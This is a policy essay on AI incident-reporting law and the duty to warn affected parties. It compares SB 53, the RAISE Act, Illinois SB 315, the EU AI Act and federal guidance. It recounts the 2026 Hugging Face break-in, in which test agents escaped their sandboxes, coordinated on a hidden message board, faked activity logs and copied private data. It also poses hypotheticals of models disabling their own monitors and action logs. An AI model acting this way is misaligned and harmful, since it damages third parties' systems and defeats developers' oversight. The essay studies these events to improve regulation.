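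The agency must also be free to warn the people a report shows to be in danger. In Ortega's example, the first useful thing it does is call the electricity grid's operator. A confidentiality rule as strict as the CPSC's could delay that call, so an AI law would need an exception for urgent warnings.

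## The case for warning the public and the people affected

In Ortega's example, the developer calls an agency, which then calls the electricity grid's operator. Supporters of public warning want the developer to call the operator directly and eventually tell the public what happened. They can also accept a duty to notify an agency, but they deny that this alone fulfills a company's duty to the people its system endangers.

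### Why telling the agency may not be enough

A customer who installs an AI agent chooses to take a risk in return for some benefit. The owner of a website that the agent breaks into didn't choose that risk and gains nothing from it, so the owner has a stronger claim than the customer to know about the danger. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about risks, and none to tell civil society. The argument for warning the people affected is based on fairness, so it holds even if a warning prevents no harm, but it doesn't settle how much detail they should get, or how quickly.

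Public knowledge can also pressure a company to change when an agency will not. After the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to safety concerns by promising outside evaluators more access. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) reports that by early October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

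It is unclear how much of this the publicity caused, but little of it would have happened if the only account of the break-in had been in a confidential file. The pressure came after the harm, and it seems to have come more from employees and officials than from voters or investors, whom supporters of public warning also have in mind.

A confidential report can also make it easier for a developer to defend not warning the public, because a developer that has told an agency about a new kind of escape can truthfully say that it informed the authorities. If the agency then did nothing, the report would have protected only the developer's reputation.

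Leaving disclosure to the companies has a similar weakness. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord whose commitments President Trump called "morally binding". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) object that under such a system a company shares only what it wants to. They cite OpenAI, which disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and at least one later incident only after outsiders had revealed them.

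Urgency is a reason to warn people directly when the developer already knows whom its agent has harmed. According to NPR, OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks, so the owner of a system may not know that they got in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case. An owner who is warned promptly can cancel the credentials, but they keep working while a warning passes through an agency.

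### The party already affected

A prompt warning matters most to a specific third party, such as the owner of a hacked server. After an incident, the developer can often identify the owner and give a warning the owner can act on, which meets the *Restatement*'s two hardest conditions.

Research on data breaches gives some idea of how much such notices help. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) used differences in when US states adopted notification laws to estimate the laws' effect. They found an average reduction of about 6.1% in identity theft caused by breaches. The effect is modest, but consumers who receive a breach notice can do little except watch their accounts. An organization with its own engineers can probably do much more with a warning.

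The usual objections to warnings are weak when the developer privately warns a single organization. The message alarms nobody else, and its technical details are of little use to an attacker unless it leaks. The developer may worry that the message will give the victim evidence for a lawsuit, which is a reason for the law to require it instead of relying on goodwill.

A developer can warn only the victims it knows about, and OpenAI had to review months of its agents' activity to find them. Nolan reports that it had alerted more than 100 organizations by the start of October. A law would also have to specify whether an organization counts as affected if an agent tried and failed to break in. I would include serious failed attempts, since the organization can still strengthen its defenses. The warning must also reach someone who can act on it, and an email to a government's general inbox may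 not.

### Users of the product

Users may not have been harmed, but they can change how they use the product. Someone who learns that an agent sometimes ignores spending limits can disconnect it from their bank account. This could matter to many people. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's agent system, Muse, reached more than four million users soon after its release in September 2026. They also report that half of the AI agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and that most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer.

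Whether users would act on a warning depends a great deal on the warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that a connection might not be secure. Browsers also show these connection warnings for many harmless sites, which is one plausible reason people ignore them.

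Graphic warnings on cigarette packs led more smokers to try to quit, though the great majority kept smoking. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 smokers to four weeks of packs with either graphic pictures or the usual text warning on the side. Of those given packs with pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those given text only. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking.

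Unlike most statements about AI, browser warnings appear when the user has to decide, and they offer an obvious alternative, which is to leave the site. A system card published on the day of a model's release does neither, and most users will never open it. Warning users when an agent asks for access to their email, and telling them what went wrong with that permission last month, seems much more likely to work.

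### The whole public

Most people have no connection to the agent or the system it attacked. A warning that agents sometimes break into computers gives them little to do beyond the usual security precautions.

The public's options after an incident are mostly political. People can vote, complain to a representative, or refuse to buy from the company, and they can do these things just as well a month later. A statement to the public is therefore more like a company's published accounts than a warning label. Few people read published accounts, but those who do include journalists, investors and rivals, who can tell everyone else if something is wrong.

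A victim needs immediate instructions, while the public statement should give facts that someone can check, such as when the developer discovered the incident and what it has changed since. The developer can delay the public statement until the victim has repaired its system, and the argument from accountability still holds.

Small organizations can use published documents to check whether a company follows its own safety policy, as the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published a policy in May 2026 that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project checked the system cards of OpenAI's next three major releases and found no tiers in any of them. It alleges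 that OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework and rated GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks as "critical". But that framework does not cover loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

One advantage of publication is that the Midas Project needed no subpoena or source inside the company. But it could only show that an assessment was missing. If OpenAI had published a low risk tier for loss of control, an outsider would have found it very hard to check whether the tier was right. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, also points out that the law lets companies choose their own rules. A developer could therefore avoid this kind of criticism by promising less.

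Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that includes businesses throughout the supply chain as well as developers. They also argue that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead the people investigating them. Without common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, they expect transparency efforts to be unreliable. They are asking for better evidence from more people, not demanding that companies warn the public. But a public warning can be no better than what the company knows, so it depends on that evidence.

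### Employees as a channel

If a company does not warn anyone, its employees may be the only people who can. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

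The signers asked for less than the title of their letter suggests. They accepted that once an adequate process for reporting concerns existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public, and they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

One of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

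The law has changed only a little since then. California's SB 53 protects some employees who disclose dangers, but only if the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

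Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Twenty-two groups wrote to a Senate committee chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By August, Congress had passed neither.

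On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It told reporters they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company later said they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns.

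The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in at the company's request. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, but he says he never shared its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that all three deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press.

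OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). People use disappearing messages to hide misconduct, but also out of ordinary caution. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good security reasons to protect.

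Even if OpenAI's account is right, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking, because the company has not explained publicly what the three researchers should have done differently. The researchers say colleagues are already afraid to speak up. The three may also have had no legal protection. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private organizations or the press, and he thinks it probably shouldn't. So the legally safe way for an employee to raise a concern outside the company is to go to an agency, and the public may never hear what the agency learns.

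Warning only the company can achieve very little. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about two employees who, according to *The New York Times*, had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the employees had received a written reply like the one EPA requires, they would have learned that they could take their warning to an agency.

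### Alarm, attackers and vague statements

Critics of public warning worry that people will stop listening. When the 2024 letter appeared, a sympathetic journalist admitted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the argument about AI safety had begun to feel "a bit tedious", because the harms so far had been more funny than frightening. That complaint no longer holds after the incidents of 2026, but people would soon grow bored again if they were notified of every failed safeguard. The browser study suggests that people can still take warnings seriously when most warnings are about real dangers. A law could therefore reserve public announcements for a small number of serious incidents and require a private message to every victim.

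Publication can also help attackers, and Kolt and colleagues leave the general public off their list of recipients for incident reports. For most incidents, though, a company can disclose what happened without revealing how. It can say that an agent entered a health portal and copied files, for example, without naming the flaw the agent used. In some cases even the bare fact will be dangerous, for instance if thousands of other portals have the same unfixed flaw. Those cases justify delaying publication until a set date.

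Vague statements seem to me the most serious of these problems, because a company's lawyers have a strong incentive to write them. In early October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organizations to "misaligned agent activity". A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the agents broke into a hundred networks or failed to log in a few times. An AI law could require every such statement to give the date of discovery, the kind of system involved, what the agent did there, and whether the company has fixed the cause.

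A company could still answer each of those items misleadingly, and most readers would have nothing to compare the answers with. An agency that had already received the full confidential report could check the public version against it.

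## What AI laws already require developers to report

California and the European Union already require leading AI developers to report some incidents to an agency, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. The US federal government has published guidance and demanded disclosure, but neither has the force of law. Most of these rules apply only after something has gone wrong, so an AI developer can often stay silent when a heater manufacturer or chemical company would have to report.

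### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

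- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this *results in* death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes *harm*.
- A developer loses control of a model, *causing* death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially *increased* catastrophic risk.

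The italicized words exclude many incidents. If a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would normally not have to report it until someone was hurt. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into a bank's network, the company would have to report it only if the agent injured someone, caused a catastrophe or deceived its developer in the way the last item describes.

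A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

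Deception is the only item on the list that can require a report before anyone has been harmed, but the requirement has two limits. First, it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer doesn't have to report that a model disabled its monitor in a test designed to see whether it would, but may have to if the model does so during an ordinary coding job. Second, the developer must decide whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that already knew its models sometimes deceived it could argue that one more case did not increase the risk, much as Elementis argued that its cancer study gave EPA no new information.

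California's legislators seem to have wanted more than this, since they wrote in the law's findings that reporting would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. A dangerous capability is a hazard, but the law's definition of "critical safety incident" mostly requires harm to have occurred. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three of the law's definitions, not including this one.

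### California's clock, form and fine

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 does not define "discovering", and it has no equivalent of the CPSC's presumption that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found. A developer that reviews its logs slowly may therefore get a later deadline.

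The required report is short. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces the section that lists its contents:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

The list omits a chronology, a count of the people affected and a plan to fix the problem, all of which would help an agency decide what to do. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can report incidents through the same system, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

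Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, and the CPSC's cap for a related series of violations is 17 times as high. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report critical safety incidents but face no fine under this law if they don't.

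### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

The part of SB 53 closest to a hazard notice applies whether or not an incident has occurred. It requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally. Developers often use a new model inside the company for months before they sell it, for example to write code or run experiments. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

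If an assessment concluded that an internal model might circumvent the company's oversight and that the consequences could be catastrophic, that conclusion would belong in the next summary even if nothing had gone wrong. The office receives the summaries in confidence and must limit access to staff who need them.

The summaries still differ greatly from the notices that EPA receives. They are due on a schedule, so a developer that found a serious problem the day after filing could wait three months to report it. They cover only catastrophic risk, which leaves out the risk that an agent might empty a few thousand bank accounts. They summarize the company's own assessments, so their value depends on what it chose to examine. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses risks from internal use, but a vague framework would be easy to comply with.

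Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary gives the public some information about hazards, but only at the time of release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor first signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers had yet to pass. The final version came on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed and replaced the earlier text. The new text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, along with the definition of catastrophic risk.

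The deadline is much shorter. A frontier developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report by refusing to reach a conclusion, and it resembles the standard in Section 15(b). However, it applies only to incidents that have already happened, whereas a manufacturer's duty can begin with information about what its product might do. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

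Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services and contain the same four items as in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns the company, but its penalty section does not make each day that an incident goes unreported a new violation.

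Large developers in New York must also submit summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Unlike in California, a developer needs the office's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months. The office can also write rules, and the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require reports of near misses or worrying test results without new legislation. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law.

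Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The enrolled text, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, uses the same four-part definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state also adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, the 24-hour rule and the same two levels of penalty. Developers must report to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois also requires regular summaries of risk from internal use.

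Illinois's main addition is an annual audit, which neither of the other states requires. From 2028, a large frontier developer there must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. An auditor with good access to a company's records might find an incident that the company never reported, as the FDA's inspectors did at Novo Nordisk. But the auditor would apply the same narrow definition of an incident, so it could not fault a developer for failing to report a hazard.

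### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also describe possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
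- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These harms can be far smaller than a catastrophe under California's law, since one death is enough and nobody has to show that 50 were possible. A single death can count in California too, but only if it results from a loss of control of the model or interference with its weights. In the EU, a death that a chatbot contributed to could count even if the company had full control of the model.

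The definition is less clear about a hack that copies data and does no other damage. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding. They doubt that the law's own wording covers the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law did cover that event but may not cover future ones.

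Article 55 gives no number of days. The numbers are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Its clock starts when a company learns that its model was involved. The first report is due within:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
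- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Companies have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, perhaps because an early report can limit an attack that is still spreading, while the model's role in a death may take longer to establish. The deadlines apply only to companies that sign. Any other company would have to persuade the AI Office that it had not delayed unduly.

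Reports under the Code also cover much more than California's form does. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes an analysis of the cause and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses, but the duty to report begins only when a serious incident occurs.

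A different part of the Code comes closer to a duty to report hazards. Before releasing a model, a company must give the AI Office a document explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the document if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation. This resembles Ortega's proposal to make developers report any event that weakens a safety claim, but the Code doesn't include the proposal's 24-hour deadline.

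Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### Federal demands and guidance

The US federal government has asked for much broader reporting than the states have, but it requires much less. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the White House task force wants companies to report any "rogue behavior" by their products. The 20 visa applications that prompted this demand would probably count, though they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

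The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first formal meeting, on October 15, did not cover any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael's reporting system is supposed to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

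This approach fits the administration's stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President Vance repeated that preference in September, when the White House released its accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In November, the task force recommended that agencies ease companies' liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility (Newsroom America, 2026, *Media Monitor*). The plan is mainly for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. It offers little to a developer whose own agent carried out the attack, even though that developer usually has the most information to disclose.

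The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more precise. It lists ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. A control incident can include an unauthorized payment, an unauthorized message to an outsider or misuse of a physical machine. The agent must have acted without instruction from either its operator or an attacker. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, that is not a control incident under the guidance, although it might still be a cybersecurity incident.

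The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This wording suits AI better than the FDA's malfunction rule does, because it can cover an attempt that a safeguard blocked, for instance when no other safeguard was in place.

Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies. It also recommends that companies keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what their agents did and write a report afterwards. These steps would produce much better evidence than California's short form, but a company can skip them without penalty.

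Parts of the system do not exist yet. The guidance leaves a common scale for incident severity to future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed areas to develop, including the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibility between developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

### The House bill

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. The bill would create the first general federal incident-reporting duty for AI developers, and it would require reports in a wider range of situations than state laws do. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, so a test result alone could require a report.

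Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the thresholds for reporting, after consulting developers and other experts. If it set a high threshold for dangerous capabilities, the duty to report could be little broader than California's. Developers would have seven days to report, and the department would then have 48 hours to pass reports of the most serious incidents to leaders in Congress.

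The bill had apparently not become law by November 30, when Fischer and Presta published their review of the rules.

### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Congress can pass a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws. The Trump administration wants a single federal AI law instead of a patchwork of state ones, and Pozza, Scott and White write that the RAISE Act is in tension with that aim. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The law firm Alston & Bird expected that legal challenges to the RAISE Act and other state laws might soon follow.

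An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not seem to have acted. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar (Capitol News Illinois). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still wrote that US reporting requirements came mostly from state rules, and they expected the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on time.

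All three states have also prepared for a federal system. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can choose to follow that standard instead, but breaking it then violates SB 53, so even a voluntary federal document could become binding on a developer that opts in. New York has a similar rule but also requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

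### When the duty begins

Suppose a developer's engineers find that a new model, which only employees can use, sometimes switches off the log of its actions. It has done this 40 times without hurting anyone or touching any outside system.

Under a rule like Section 15(b), the company would probably have to report within 24 hours, though it could first investigate for up to 10 working days if it was unsure how serious the problem was. Under a rule like Section 8(e), it would have 30 days to report if the evidence reasonably supported the conclusion that the model posed a substantial risk. Both duties would come from what the engineers had learned about the model.

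Under SB 53, the company would first decide whether switching off a log was deceptive, and then whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If the company decided that either test was not met, the state might learn of the problem only from a later summary of risk from internal use, and only if the company had assessed it. New York and Illinois would apply the same tests but give the company less time. Article 55 would not apply, because nobody had been harmed. The behavior is probably a control incident under the federal guidance, but the company could decide not to report it. Moran's bill comes closest to the older laws, because the discovery might itself count as a dangerous capability.

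| Rule | What starts the duty | Time allowed | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, incidents | One of four kinds of incident, most of which require harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53, internal use | A regular schedule | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
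| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
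| EU AI Act, Article 55 | An incident that leads to serious harm | No undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House demand | "Rogue behavior" by a model | Immediately | Federal government | None named |
| Federal guidance | A control incident or near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |
| House bill (not law) | A dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Seven days | Commerce Department | Up to $2 million, according to InternetUA |
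| Section 15(b), consumer products | Information about a possible hazard or a broken safety rule | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | CPSC | $17.15 million for a related series |
| Section 8(e), chemicals | Information that suggests a substantial risk | 30 days | EPA | A daily fine with no overall cap |

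## What was and was not reported in the AI incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Over the following months, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken out of tests or entered other organizations' systems. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that none of these cases had clearly met the law's reporting threshold.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there were. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of them all.

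### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards, and the other was a research model that the company never intended to release. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to see the full extent of their abilities.

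The agents escaped and looked for the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Around 1,200 agents found an unauthorized message board that other agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the dates below come from two OpenAI publications, a technical report from August and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

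- **May 12:** During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents find the note and add their own.
- **May 26:** Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team inside OpenAI notices some message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.
- **June 26–27:** Agents take control of an internal server. A monitoring tool raises an alert the next day, and staff trace the suspicious activity to a hacking test. They decide that the test can continue.
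- **July 4–7:** The overloaded server fails. On July 5, staff discover that someone has gained administrator access to it, and they take it offline. OpenAI tells the maker of the server's software about a flaw on July 6. It resumes the tests on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board.
- **July 11–13:** Agents break into Hugging Face and copy private code and a limited amount of data.
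- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the attack. It does not know whose agents were responsible.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's own data.
- **July 19–20:** A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 it finds evidence that its own agents were involved, and it tells Hugging Face the same day.
- **July 21:** OpenAI tells the public.

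Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

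Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told the victim, Hugging Face, within a day and the public within two. But staff had noticed the first signs in late May, about 55 days before the company contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why their communication mattered, although another team at the company had seen some of these messages weeks before.

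Almost everything known about what staff understood in May comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior, but Mission Local reports that their review covered only June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the problem or responded to it. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether it ignored or missed them would matter a great deal under a law that counts the reporting deadline from when a company knows of a hazard.

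### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm or a catastrophe, and neither occurred. The fourth, deception, has three parts, which Arnold and Llerena applied to the facts in July.

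They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the requirement of deception much easier to satisfy.

The second part excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the exclusion as covering the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would escape and attack a real company.

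The last part, that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the break-in far from a catastrophe as the law defines it. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models are now capable enough for a real loss of control.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed findings, so he judged the incident without some of the evidence on deception. This illustrates an objection that Arnold and Llerena make to the law. A company has to report an incident only if it has already concluded that the incident both involved deception and raised the risk of a catastrophe, but an agency needs the report to find out whether it did. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm, and would let them send a simple notice first and the details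 later.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Whether EU law required a report

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but does not give the date of the notice. If the five-day limit in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice applied, the notice was due by July 25.

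Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to send anything. On the narrow reading, which Fischer and Presta find plausible, the break-in was not a "serious incident", because it caused none of the harms on the Act's list. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also notes some doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test at all.

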